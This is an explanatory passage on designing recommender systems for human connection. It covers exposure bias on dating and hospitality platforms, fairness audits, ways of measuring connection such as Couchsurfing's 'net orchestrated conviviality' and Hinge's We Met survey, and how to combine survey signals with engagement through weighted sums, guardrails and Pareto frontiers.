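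Couchers.org, a non-profit alternative to the hospitality site Couchsurfing, describes a similar pattern on Couchsurfing in *Host Finding and the Super-Host Effect*. It says that Couchsurfing limits 95% of users to ten requests a week, so travellers write to the hosts with the most references, who then gain even more. It says new hosts get no requests and drop out, while popular hosts tire of hosting. The mechanism is plausible, but the account comes from a competitor and includes no figures on the effect.

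A South Korean dating platform recommended popular women to men more often, even though these women were less likely to accept messages. Çeldir (2023), in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, worked with Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang on 15 months of the platform's records, covering 198,857 men and 39,939 women. Users rated the people they were shown from 1 to 5 for attractiveness. Each extra point in a person's average rating was associated with 64% more recommendations, after controlling for gender, age and several other traits. Yet women with above-average ratings accepted only 7.8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for other women.

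Çeldir then trained a model on the records to predict who would open a profile, send a message or accept one, and used it to simulate three ways of choosing recommendations. The first maximised revenue, which came from opened profiles and sent messages. The second maximised matches, and the third chose people at random. The last column compares how often the average popular person and the average less popular person were shown.

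| Recommendations | Objective | Messages | Matches | Popular people's exposure relative to others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women shown to men | Revenue | 561,462 | 81,295 | 2.7 times |
| | Matches | 453,686 | 111,845 | 1.3 times |
| | None (random) | 242,881 | 35,887 | equal |
| Men shown to women | Revenue | 99,870 | 44,793 | 2.8 times |
| | Matches | 97,799 | 45,443 | 2.6 times |
| | None (random) | 36,089 | 16,316 | equal |

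When the platform showed women to men, changing the objective from revenue to matches cut messages by 19%, raised matches by 38% and removed most of the bias towards popular women. When it showed men to women, the change made little difference. Popular men were only slightly choosier than other men, so showing them more often produced both more messages and more matches. Optimising for matches can therefore still leave less popular men out.

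In a further model with two periods, Çeldir found that a platform hoping to attract new users has a reason to favour matches, while one that has stopped growing goes back to maximising revenue. Matched users may also leave, so a platform that earns money from their searching has another reason to hold back good matches.

### Checking who is left out

The simplest check is the share of users who receive no contact over, say, a month. Calculating this requires the company's own logs, because outsiders rarely see which people or posts the system could have shown but didn't. A second check is how concentrated exposure is, measured by the Gini coefficient or the share that goes to the top 1%. The two checks can rank plans differently. In the crowding example, the second plan has the lowest Gini coefficient but leaves out ten people whom the third plan includes. Reviewers should calculate both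 within each group as well as across the platform, or they will miss cases like the minority whose top 1% received most of its exposure.

The third check compares reply rates by group, for requests sent and requests received. If one group's requests often go unanswered, the recommender may be sending its members to people who are already overloaded, or the recipients may be prejudiced. Looking only at requests to people who still have time to answer helps distinguish the two explanations.

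A small group can get few replies by chance, even when it is treated fairly. If half of all requests normally get a reply, a group that sends 20 requests has a 6% chance of getting six replies or fewer. An audit that flags groups with so few replies would therefore flag two or three out of 40 such groups by chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify when there is too little data to detect unfairness.

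These checks also help with changes that seem unrelated to fairness. LinkedIn tests whether an update affects some users more than others even when the average doesn't move. Fortune (2020) reported that the company had found unequal effects from changes as minor as whether people reset their password by text message or email. LinkedIn is so large that a bias of a few percent can affect thousands of careers. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), which examines the tool recruiters use to find candidates, argues that outside audits are still necessary.

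### The cost of equal exposure

A platform can object that attention is scarce and that equal exposure would waste it on poor matches. Çeldir's experiment seems to support this but can't show how much of the loss comes from treating people equally. Its random recommendations produced only about a third as many matches as the ones chosen to maximise matches, but they ignored individual taste as well as popularity. A fairer test, which Çeldir did not run, would still choose people to suit each user but limit how often any one person appears.

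Changes at LinkedIn suggest that a platform can include more people with little loss of engagement. Its "People You May Know" feature had learned mostly from frequent users and increasingly favoured them. LinkedIn began ranking members lower if they already had many unanswered invitations. Members sent 1% fewer invitations, but the people receiving them visited 1% more often. A separate change gave frequent and infrequent users equal representation among qualified suggestions. Infrequent users received 5.44% more invitations and made 4.8% more connections, with no major effect on frequent users. The number of members with too many invitations fell by half after LinkedIn's changes. All these figures are LinkedIn's own, reported by VentureBeat.

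LinkedIn got these results by equalising exposure only among qualified suggestions, so it did not have to show people unsuitable contacts. Newcomers would not benefit from being shown to many uninterested people anyway. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, because a system that relies on past behaviour has the least evidence about the people it has rarely shown.

Past behaviour can also reflect prejudice, and an algorithm that accurately predicts matches from it will repeat that prejudice. The developers of Breeze, a Dutch dating app whose algorithm learns from earlier users' preferences, noticed that people with darker skin seemed less likely to get a match. They raised this with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In September 2023 the institute decided that Breeze was right to suspect discrimination and had to prevent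 it, according to *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*. Breeze charges users for each match, so it already had a financial reason to produce as many as possible.

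## Choosing an outcome: what counts as connection and how to measure it

A dating app that charges for each match, as Breeze does, has an objective closer to what its users want than an app that counts swipes. But two people can match and never meet, or meet once and never speak again. Anyone designing a system to help people connect first has to decide which of these results it should aim for. That choice determines what to record, whom to survey and how long to wait before judging a change to the system.

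### Five meanings of connection

Designers use the word "connection" for at least five outcomes, and researchers have ways of measuring each of them.

| Outcome | Common measure | How quickly it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to someone | Inclusion of Other in the Self scale: choose one of seven pairs of circles, from separate to almost fully overlapping | Within an hour |
| Being less lonely | UCLA Loneliness Scale: 20 questions, or a three-question version scored from 3 to 9 | Usually months |
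| Having useful weak ties | Number of acquaintances in different jobs or circles, and what comes of knowing them | Ties within days, benefits over months or years |
| Trusting strangers | A question on whether most people can be trusted | Years |
| Less hostility between groups | Feeling thermometer: rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) | Days or weeks, though the change may fade |

These outcomes can change independently. Someone with hundreds of useful acquaintances can be lonely, and a feed can soften people's views of their political opponents without helping them make friends. A chatbot might lower a person's loneliness score without introducing them to anyone.

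Even friendship and trust don't always go together. Couchsurfing, where travellers stay with strangers for free, asked its members to rate friendship and trust on separate scales. Adamic, Lauterbach and colleagues analysed 3 million pairs of these ratings in *Rating Friends Without Making Enemies* (2011) and found only a moderate correlation, 0.57. Members nearly always trusted their close friends, but they also trusted many people who were not close friends.

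Closeness changes faster than loneliness or trust in strangers. In a 1997 experiment by Arthur Aron and colleagues, pairs of strangers who spent 45 minutes answering increasingly personal questions felt closer afterwards than pairs who made small talk. Loneliness is much more stable. When Daniel Russell retested people on the UCLA loneliness scale after a year, their two scores had a correlation of 0.73. Trust in strangers changes even more slowly. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, about a quarter of a percentage point a year. A three-month trial will not detect a change that small. It could detect whether a guest trusts a particular host, but the designer should report that as trust in the host, not trust in strangers.

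Detecting small effects also requires large surveys. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. A designer who cares about loneliness may therefore have to guide decisions with a quicker measure, such as whether people had a good conversation this week, and check once or twice a year that loneliness falls as that measure improves.

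### When weaker ties are more useful

Weaker ties are sometimes more useful than close ones. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances are often more help than friends in finding a job, because friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news.

Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) tested this on LinkedIn in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*. Over five years, LinkedIn had randomly varied its "People You May Know" suggestions, so that some members formed more weak ties than others. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who made 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. The researchers looked at which new ties led to jobs.

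The answer depended on the measure of tie strength. When strength meant the number of connections two people had in common, moderately weak ties led to the most job moves, and very weak and very strong ties were less useful. When strength meant how much the two people interacted, the weakest ties led to the most job moves. Weak ties also helped more in highly digital industries, while strong ties helped more in less digital ones.

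An objective that rewarded closeness would therefore have steered many LinkedIn members towards people less likely to help them find a job. But the researchers counted jobs, so their result gives no reason to favour weak ties on a platform meant to reduce loneliness.

### Couchsurfing's "net orchestrated conviviality"

In 2007 Couchsurfing adopted an unusually direct measure of whether it was bringing people together. The designer Tristan Harris, in *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, describes how it worked. The company took the number of days that two members had spent together and estimated how many hours that came to. It asked both people how good the experience had been. It then subtracted the time people had spent on the website, which it treated as a cost:

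net orchestrated conviviality = hours together that both people found good − hours on the site

Suppose a host and a guest spend eight hours together and both enjoy it, for a total of 16 hours. If arranging the visit took them a combined four hours on the site, the net result is 16 − 4 = 12 hours. If it took 20 hours, perhaps because the guest had to write to dozens of hosts, the net result is 16 − 20 = −4 hours. An engagement objective would score the second case higher because they spent five times as long on the site.

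Time on the site is the sum of each person's hours, so time together must be too. Counting the visit as eight hours in total, instead of eight hours for each person, would cut the first result from 12 to 4.

The larger difficulty is deciding whose time to subtract. In a simplified example, 100 travellers each spend four hours on the site looking for a host, and the hosts spend no time there. Thirty travellers find a host, and each visit again lasts eight hours. Host and guest both enjoy 25 of the visits, and the other five go badly.

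| What the company counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good visits, minus site time of the 30 who found a host | 400 − 120 | 280 |
| Good visits, minus everyone's site time | 400 − 400 | 0 |
| Good visits, minus everyone's site time and the hours of bad visits | 400 − 400 − 80 | −80 |

The first line suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the people who got through it. The second includes the 70 travellers who found nobody, but the total doesn't show how they fared. If every visit had lasted twice as long, the total would have been 400, and those 70 people would still have lost four hours each. A designer needs to report both the total and the share of people who never meet anyone.

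That share can be large. In *A Community of Strangers*, Parigi, State and colleagues (2013) randomly sampled 10,000 American members of Couchsurfing and found that only 2,941 had recorded a tie to another member by the end of 2010. Some of the rest may never have looked for a host or a guest, and others may have met people without recording it. A measure based on reported meetings cannot distinguish either group from members who tried and failed to meet someone.

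The third line of the table corrects another weakness. In the formula as Harris describes it, a visit that somebody hated adds nothing to the score but subtracts nothing either, so a platform could raise its score by arranging more visits of every kind, including dangerous ones. Subtracting bad hours would still be inadequate for assault, which no number of pleasant visits can offset, so safety works better as a guardrail. The deduction for site time makes a guardrail more important, because it penalizes the time people spend reading a stranger's profile before agreeing to sleep in their home.

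### Whether people answer honestly

The measure depends on people admitting that a visit went badly, which Couchsurfing members rarely did in public. Teng, Lauterbach and Adamic, in *I rate you. You rate me. Should we do so publicly?*, counted more than 2.2 million positive references and only 839 negative ones. Members were franker in the private trust ratings, where 6% of answers were "I do not trust this person".

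Adamic and colleagues surveyed 527 members to find out why. Some feared a bad reference in return. Others thought the visit had been a mismatch and the other person did not deserve to suffer for it. Many unhappy members wrote nothing. As reasons for leaving no reference, 32% of respondents cited a neutral experience and 12% a negative one. One woman who said she was almost raped was too frightened to write a reference, though she reported the incident to Couchsurfing and gave the man the lowest private trust rating.

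Visibility also makes people's answers converge. When two members rated their friendship and could see each other's ratings, the ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.39 for trust ratings, which were hidden. This gap may exist because friendship is more mutual than trust, but Teng and colleagues found a similar effect on Epinions, a product review site where users could rate each other's reviews under their own names or anonymously. They compared one rating of each kind from 7,484 people who had done both. The named ratings averaged 4.76 out of 5, and the anonymous ratings averaged 4.01.

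A company that wants to know whether a meeting was good should ask both people privately and treat no reply as missing data. If people who enjoyed their meetings reply more often than people who didn't, counting only the replies makes the meetings look better than they were. The company can estimate this bias by phoning a random sample of the people who did not reply.

### Whether the tie lasts

Time spent together is a weak guide to friendship. In the Couchsurfing data, the number of days one member had hosted another correlated at only 0.28 with how close a friend the host considered the guest, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in closeness. The correlation was stronger for days spent travelling together, at 0.40, probably because people choose to travel with those they already like. A formula based on hours scores a guest who stays a week and is never heard from again seven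 times as high as a one-day visitor who becomes a lifelong friend.

Couchsurfing's history suggests that a platform can get better at arranging meetings while the meetings come to matter less. The sociologists Paolo Parigi and Karen Cook found that, as ratings accumulated, members started relationships more easily but formed weaker ones, according to Stanford News' *Trust erodes over time in the online world, Stanford experts say* (2015). An early member recalled talking to his first guest until late at night. Later members, who could read a great deal about each other in advance, chose guests more deliberately and found the encounters more predictable. The site also grew much larger over those years and attracted different people, so ratings may not be the only cause. Asking hosts and guests six months later whether they were still in touch would have shown the decline, whatever its cause.

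The formula does not establish Harris's claim that the resulting hours would never have existed without Couchsurfing. A traveller who had a good evening with a host might have had one in a hostel, and some members who stay together were friends before they joined. Couchsurfing could exclude existing friends from the count, since it asked members how they had met. To estimate what travellers would have done otherwise, it would have needed a comparison group, such as people who narrowly failed to find a host.

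These flaws are all easier to repair than those of a click-based measure, because the formula at least starts from something members value. Couchsurfing still describes its purpose in similar terms. When it relaunched its platform in May 2026, it said one question had guided every decision: "will this actually bring people together?" Its account of the relaunch does not include a numerical measure of this.

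### Hinge's "We Met"

The dating app Hinge asks a simpler version of Couchsurfing's question through "We Met", a feature it introduced in October 2018. Hinge had found that people who exchange phone numbers in the app meet four days later on average, so it surveys both people four days after an exchange, according to Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date*. The survey asks whether they met, and then asks those who say yes whether their date is "the type of person you'd like to see again" (Refinery29, *This Dating App Is Now Allowing You To Rate Your Date*, 2018).

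Hinge doesn't show a member's answers to the other person, which removes the main reason Couchsurfing members had for being polite. Hinge's *What is We Met* says the company uses the answers only to improve recommendations and keep members safe. People can also report a date who was disrespectful. CNN Business (2018) gave standing someone up or getting too drunk as examples of what members might tell the company.

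Engadget (2018) reported that in Hinge's early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second. Because these figures differ, it makes sense to ask people whether they want to meet again as well as whether they enjoyed the date. But a second date needs two willing people. If 72% of the people on each side want one, both people could want one after anywhere from 44% to 72% of dates, or after 52% if their answers were unrelated. Hinge asks both people, so it can calculate the actual share, and designers should use that figure.

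"We Met" has some of the same gaps as Couchsurfing's measure. Hinge asks only people who exchanged numbers, so members who never get a match do not appear in the results. The two questions also don't measure the hours people spend swiping or whether a couple is still together a year later. The phrase "type of person" makes the answer more useful for predicting someone's taste than for judging whether the introduction helped them.

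A company that has such data may still judge itself by other measures. Hinge (2025) reported that its new recommendation algorithm led to a double-digit percentage rise in matches, which happen inside the app.

### Time Well Spent at Facebook

Joe Edelman, who developed Couchsurfing's measures, later coined the phrase "Time Well Spent" for a family of similar measures and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Harris, according to RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman*. The idea is to judge a product by whether people are glad they spent time on it. Harris suggests that a professional network could count the job offers people were excited to get, minus the time they spent on the site. A cooking site could count the dinners it led to and the articles people were glad they read, minus the reading and scrolling they regretted. According to Edelman's profile on the Alignment Forum, these survey-based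 measures led directly to ranking changes at Facebook and Apple's App Store.

Facebook has made the largest attempt so far to optimize a feed for an outcome other than engagement. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs that attempt from public statements. Facebook's researchers had reviewed studies suggesting that people felt better after interacting with friends and worse after passively scrolling. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the product teams' goal from relevant content to "meaningful social interactions". The company asked a panel of thousands of users which interactions, on or off Facebook, had been meaningful. It also trained a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions, and ranked those posts higher.

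In late 2017, Facebook changed its video recommendations for the same reason, which reduced time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That was about two minutes for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users. The drop shows that the company would accept less engagement, but not that people spent the remaining time better. Facebook never published whether meaningful interactions had increased, or whether people were happier or less lonely. Its ranking model could count only activity on the site, including reactions to the posts meant to provoke outrage that publishers turned to after the change.

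Stray notes that a broader measure, life satisfaction, was available. Researchers have long asked people to rate it from 0 to 10, and the answers are reliable enough for governments to use in judging policies. It is hard to tell, though, how much of any change is due to Facebook. A standard from the engineering body IEEE proposes comparing users with non-users before and after a change to the platform. If users' average loneliness fell from 5.0 to 4.7 on the three-question scale while non-users' fell from 5.0 to 4.9, the estimated effect would be −0.2. Stray knew of no company that had published such a comparison. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption a company can avoid by giving the new ranking to a random half of its users.

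### Who chooses the outcome

Facebook left no public record of having consulted the people whose well-being it meant to improve. Not consulting users is normal in the industry. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company's designers usually think of a change, test it on old data and then run a trial on users. Users influence the result only through the clicks and survey answers that the designers choose to collect.

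Platforms could instead give each user controls and let them choose for themselves. Stray thinks controls are essential but insufficient, since most people keep the default settings. Individuals also can't choose some outcomes on their own. For example, muting angry accounts doesn't make the local neighbourhood group less hostile for everyone else.

Surveys of the public can settle the general aims. New_ Public, the organisation behind *After the Feed*, developed a list of goals for online spaces with experts and then tested it in surveys across 20 countries, according to *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (Grüning and Kamin, 2025). But agreeing on a goal such as "healthy interaction" doesn't settle how to measure it, because one community may take it to mean empathy and making everyone feel included, and another a vigorous argument about facts. A designer has to pick a measure that favours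 one or the other.

Ekstrand and colleagues would have users and other affected people make that choice together with the designers, an approach called co-design. They distinguish four levels of participation:

- in consultation, designers ask people for their opinions;
- in involvement, people contribute to some decisions;
- in participation, they guide the design and can set the agenda;
- in co-production, they have an equal say over the goals and the result.

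At the highest level, the group would help write the objective, choose the evidence for judging it and decide whether the system is fit to launch. It might also conclude that the problem does not need a recommender at all. One reason to give the group this much power is that a woman who hosts strangers knows of risks that an engineer may not think to measure. Another is that a system meant to do good can otherwise impose its designers' idea of good on people who don't share it.

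In WeBuildAI, a project Stray describes, stakeholders helped design the algorithm itself. Researchers worked with a non-profit that sends donated food to local charities. Staff, volunteer drivers and charities each helped build a model of how they would weigh factors such as travel time, neighbourhood poverty and the time since a charity's last donation. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose who gets it. On a hospitality site, hosts, guests and people who had never found a host could help build similar models to weigh good hours, safety and the share of members left out.

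Co-design has been tried far less on large platforms. Ekstrand and colleagues expect it to start with small systems, because no manageable group can represent a billion users. They acknowledge that even experts struggle to interpret the statistics involved. Participants will disagree, and a company that needs revenue may overrule them. Ekstrand and colleagues make an argument but report no trial, so it is still a hypothesis that people would trust a recommender designed this way more, or benefit more from it.

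Stray's own process is easier to fit into an existing company. The company first identifies the community its system affects, including people who don't use it, and chooses a measure of well-being with that community. It then makes that measure a target for its managers, an objective for the algorithm, or both. Finally, it checks the results and revises the measure. Setting a target for managers matters because the best remedy may be a change no ranking formula can produce, such as a chronological feed or a limit on requests.

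The last step is included because a measure can improve for a bad reason. For example, Stray notes that polarization may appear to fall because a minority has been silenced. Averages can also hide harm to one city or group. A designer who uses the feeling thermometer should therefore check who has stopped posting and whether the remaining users feel warmer toward each other.

### The charge of paternalism

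Critics object that a company should not decide what kind of social life is good for people. Grüning and Kamin, who help lead the Prosocial Design Network, accept that a design that steers people without their knowledge can be just as manipulative when it aims for kindness as when it aims for revenue.

The usual reply is that no design is neutral, because a feed has to put something first. A company that ranks by engagement has decided that a minute of angry scrolling is worth as much as a minute of anything else. This shows that engagement is not a value-free default, but it does not show that some other set of values is legitimate. A defender of engagement can still argue that clicks at least come from users, whereas a goal like "less hostility" comes from the designer.

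The charge of paternalism is stronger for some outcomes than for others. Couchsurfing and Hinge let the two people who had met judge how it went, so neither company had to decide what counted as a good meeting. The charge is strongest when a designer overrides a person's stated wishes for their own good, for example by pushing a contented loner to make friends. Reducing hostility protects the people it is aimed at, so it needs the kind of justification that a rule against harassment needs, and the people it restricts have a claim to be heard when the company sets that goal.

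YouTube made a paternalistic decision when it stopped recommending "trashy, tabloid-style" videos. Watch time for the affected group was down by half a percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and then risen. Stray quotes a YouTube executive who concluded that people had found more satisfying things to watch. The recovery is consistent with that conclusion, but watch time doesn't measure satisfaction, and asking viewers how satisfied they were would have given better evidence.

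Grüning and Kamin favour a middle course in which the company aims for a social outcome, openly explains the outcome and its methods, and lets people opt out where possible. If many people switch the new ranking off, the company has probably chosen the wrong outcome or a poor measure of it. A low opt-out rate is much weaker evidence that it chose well, because most people never change their settings.

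## Turning the outcome into a score: signals, weights and limits

A feed has to score each post in a fraction of a second, long before anyone could know whether the post made its reader less lonely. Designers therefore need evidence of value that they can collect quickly, so they gather judgements of some posts from users or raters. They then train a model to predict those judgements for every other post, and combine its predictions with the system's existing engagement predictions. Facebook did all this in 2018 to encourage conversation between friends, and leaked documents record how it chose the formula and what happened next.

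### Collecting the signals

Recommender systems used people's ratings before they used clicks. In the mid-1990s, readers of Usenet discussion groups rated posts with a single keystroke in GroupLens, one of the first recommender systems, and Netflix's early system used star ratings, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*. Few people rated everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which required no extra effort from users. Designers who go back to asking users face the same shortage of responses. The table lists the main non-engagement signals.

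| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey about one post | "Is this post worth your time?" | Few answers, and some kinds of people answer more than others |
| Quality rating | A rater or a classifier marks a page as clickbait | Someone other than the reader defines quality |
| Explicit control | "See less like this", mute, block | Few people use them, and some use them to bury rivals |
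| Language-model label | A model marks a post as hostile or informative | May not match what users think |

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop where 18 people, including staff of seven large platforms, compared their experience with these signals. Some of its conclusions rest on private data that outsiders cannot check, though it lists public evidence where its authors found any.

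A small share of users produces most of the clicks, likes and reports, but a company can avoid this imbalance in surveys by picking at random whom to ask and about which post. The answers depend heavily on the wording, though. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and on five-point scales people rarely choose anything below 4. YouTube responded with a scale made up mostly of praise, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

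A company can also cheat with wording by trying out questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers support a decision it has already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its own measures of misinformation. A reviewer should ask to see the questions a company tried and dropped.

People use explicit controls even less often. Recommender staff told Partnership on AI that only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjust one. Defaults matter more than controls. When Instagram users had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Rare signals can still be useful. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave positive feedback about 200 times as often as negative feedback. Yet when it trained a model to predict dislikes and used those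 predictions in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Language-model labels were mostly a hope at the time of the workshop, but researchers have since used them at scale, as in the study that labelled posts on X for 19 basic values. The labels take none of users' time and are available as soon as someone posts, before there are any clicks to learn from. But each label is only a guess at what a person would say, so designers need to check samples against human judgements in every language the platform serves.

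### Predicting an answer for every post

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook turns a few thousand survey answers into a score for every video in Reels, its short-video feed. Each day, a random sample of viewers answers one question about the video they have just watched, on a scale of 1 to 5: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers reweight the answers to account for people who ignore the survey, then convert each answer to a yes or a no.

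Meta uses these survey answers to train a small model whose inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, such as how likely the viewer is to engage with the video. The small model only has to learn when the engagement predictions are a poor guide to interest, which takes far less data than learning about videos from scratch. It predicts the probability that the viewer would say yes, which becomes another term in the value model. Meta also uses this prediction earlier, when gathering candidates, so the survey affects which videos reach the shortlist as well as their final order.

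The table compares the new model with the rule of thumb that Meta used before.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos picked as a match that viewers called a match (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Matching videos that the system found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test data counted as a match. A system that always predicted "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

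In a trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But Meta judged the model partly on the same survey question it had trained the model to predict, and that question is about interests. A feed of strangers' videos that matched users' interests could get the highest ratings without bringing anyone closer to a friend.

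Predictions of survey answers can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If it picks posts whose predicted answers are two standard deviations above average, the actual answers will be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. A designer should check accuracy on the kinds of post that matter most to the outcome, and collect more answers where it is poor.

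### Which signals keep people coming back

Companies want to know whether a new signal will drive users away, so much of the workshop was about retention, meaning how many people keep using the platform. Ranking by engagement already performs well. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding other signals to engagement can raise retention further.

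Participants found that actions that take time or effort, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, are better than clicks at predicting whether someone will stay. In 2012 YouTube began maximising watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

Quality ratings often help too, though slowly. After YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, its watch time took months to recover. Facebook ran the opposite experiment by switching off many of its quality terms, including the penalties for clickbait and for pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, so a company that decides on launches after two weeks would have scrapped the penalties. After two years, however, they were less active than other users.

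The evidence on surveys was thinner. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but other models were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. The Reels trial has since provided some. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provided more in *Retentive Relevance*, where they asked people whether a post made them want to come back for more like it. The answers predicted whether people returned the next day better than engagement or other survey questions did, especially for people with little history on the platform. Ranking with a model of these answers improved retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day trial. This is useful to a company, but people also return to feeds that keep them wanting more, so the question does not replace asking whether they are glad they came.

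Pinterest asks users whether posts are inspiring and relevant to them, then uses the answers to judge new ranking models before launch and to diagnose problems, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. This use of surveys is less demanding than predicting an answer for each person and post, because comparing two models requires only an average over many users. Pinterest also ranks by preferences that people state directly, such as the body types, hair patterns and skin tones they want to see, as Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* describes.

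The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that surveys are uncommon as a direct input to ranking because they are hard to word, noisy and annoying to users. But five of the seven platforms at the workshop used predicted survey answers. Platform size probably explains the difference, since a platform with a billion users can collect enough answers while annoying very few of them.

Ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes, such as well-being or polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people per group. Narrower outcomes are easier to change. When Instagram hid like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being did not change. One platform told the workshop that reducing unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers was achievable, but making people happier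 in general was not.

### Where an objective takes effect

The same measure can influence a platform at four levels, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish because people often confuse them. Executives set company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users. Teams have goals for the next six to twelve months and check their progress against a holdback group, a random set of users who don't receive the new features. The platform runs tests lasting a week or two to decide whether to launch a change. Finally, the value model ranks posts.

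A measure that changes slowly, such as loneliness, suits the yearly goals, while a predicted survey answer suits the value model. If a company adds predicted survey answers to its value model but still rejects every launch that reduces clicks, it has changed very little. A reviewer who hears that a platform "optimises for well-being" should ask whether it does so in its yearly goals, its launch decisions or its value model.

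### Weighted sums

Most value models are weighted sums. With one survey term added, the formula is

score = (weight of engagement × predicted engagement) + (weight of survey × probability of a good answer)

The survey weight sets how many likes the designer is willing to give up for one good survey answer. If a good answer is worth 20 points and a like is worth 1, that number is 20. Finding the weights that would keep the most users in the long run is difficult because each combination needs a large, long experiment, so a company can test only a few. Past data cover more combinations but don't separate the effect of the weights from differences between users.

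A weighted sum also lets a large amount of one thing make up for a serious lack of another. Facebook halved the score of posts it judged harmful, which normally pushed them far down the feed. But *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2019 one of the company's data scientists discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion, so even half their score was enough for the top of the feed. Capping each term prevents this. Where no amount of engagement should compensate for a harm, the designer should handle that harm with a separate rule instead of including it in the sum.

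The formula scores posts one at a time, so it doesn't account for a feed having too much of something. Ten posts about the same politician may each deserve a place, but few people want all ten. Partnership on AI suggests scoring whole feeds instead. Most platforms only make corrections after scoring, like the one X uses to keep a single author from dominating a feed.

### Guardrails

The second method is to maximise one measure while setting a floor for others:

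maximise engagement, subject to: guardrail measure ≥ floor

Setting a floor for a guardrail measure suits outcomes such as safety, where a designer can more easily say what is unacceptable than how many likes safety is worth. Once the designer chooses the floor, engineers can enforce it by including the measure in the ranking formula and raising its weight until the feed meets the floor.

A guardrail fails when the company can't measure it precisely enough. Detecting a drop of 0.01 standard deviations in a survey measure takes about 160,000 answers per group. With fewer, "no significant decline" may only mean that the test was too small. Small losses also add up. If each launch is allowed to lower the guardrail measure by up to 0.5%, 20 launches that each lower it by 0.4% will all pass, but together they will lower it by 7.7%. A long-running holdback group would reveal the combined loss.

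Guardrails also give a team no reason to do better than the required minimum. If a company wants more of an outcome, such as good conversations, it should therefore include that outcome in what it maximises. When Facebook's integrity staff proposed safety changes, they found that it matters a great deal which measure is the goal and which is the limit.

### Choosing a point on the Pareto frontier

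The third method postpones the choice. Engineers try many settings, measure each on every objective, and discard a setting if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier, and someone picks from them. Suppose a company has tested four settings, with these invented results.

| Setting | Engagement | Users who had a good conversation this week |
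|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% |
| B | 95 | 44% |
| C | 93 | 43% |
| D | 90 | 52% |

We can rule out setting C because B is better on both measures. The other three settings are on the frontier, so choosing between them requires judging how much engagement a good conversation is worth.

A weighted sum can select A or D, but never B. If the score is engagement plus w times the percentage of good conversations, A scores highest when w is below 0.83 and D when it is above. Even at 0.83, where A and D tie at about 133, B scores about 132. A team adjusting w to find a compromise would see engagement suddenly fall by 10 points and might conclude that no compromise existed. A guardrail that requires at least 43% good conversations would lead the team to B, which has the most engagement of the settings that qualify. The company could also give half its users A and the other half D, which averages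 95 engagement and 46% good conversations and so beats B, but half the users would then get the feed with the fewest good conversations.

The frontier is less helpful with many objectives, because almost every setting is best at something and almost none can be ruled out. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues) lists about thirty values that a recommender might serve, from connection to privacy, and some of them conflict. Chance also distorts the results, because the setting that did best in a large batch of tests probably had some luck. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends choosing the winner on one part of the data and measuring its effect on another.

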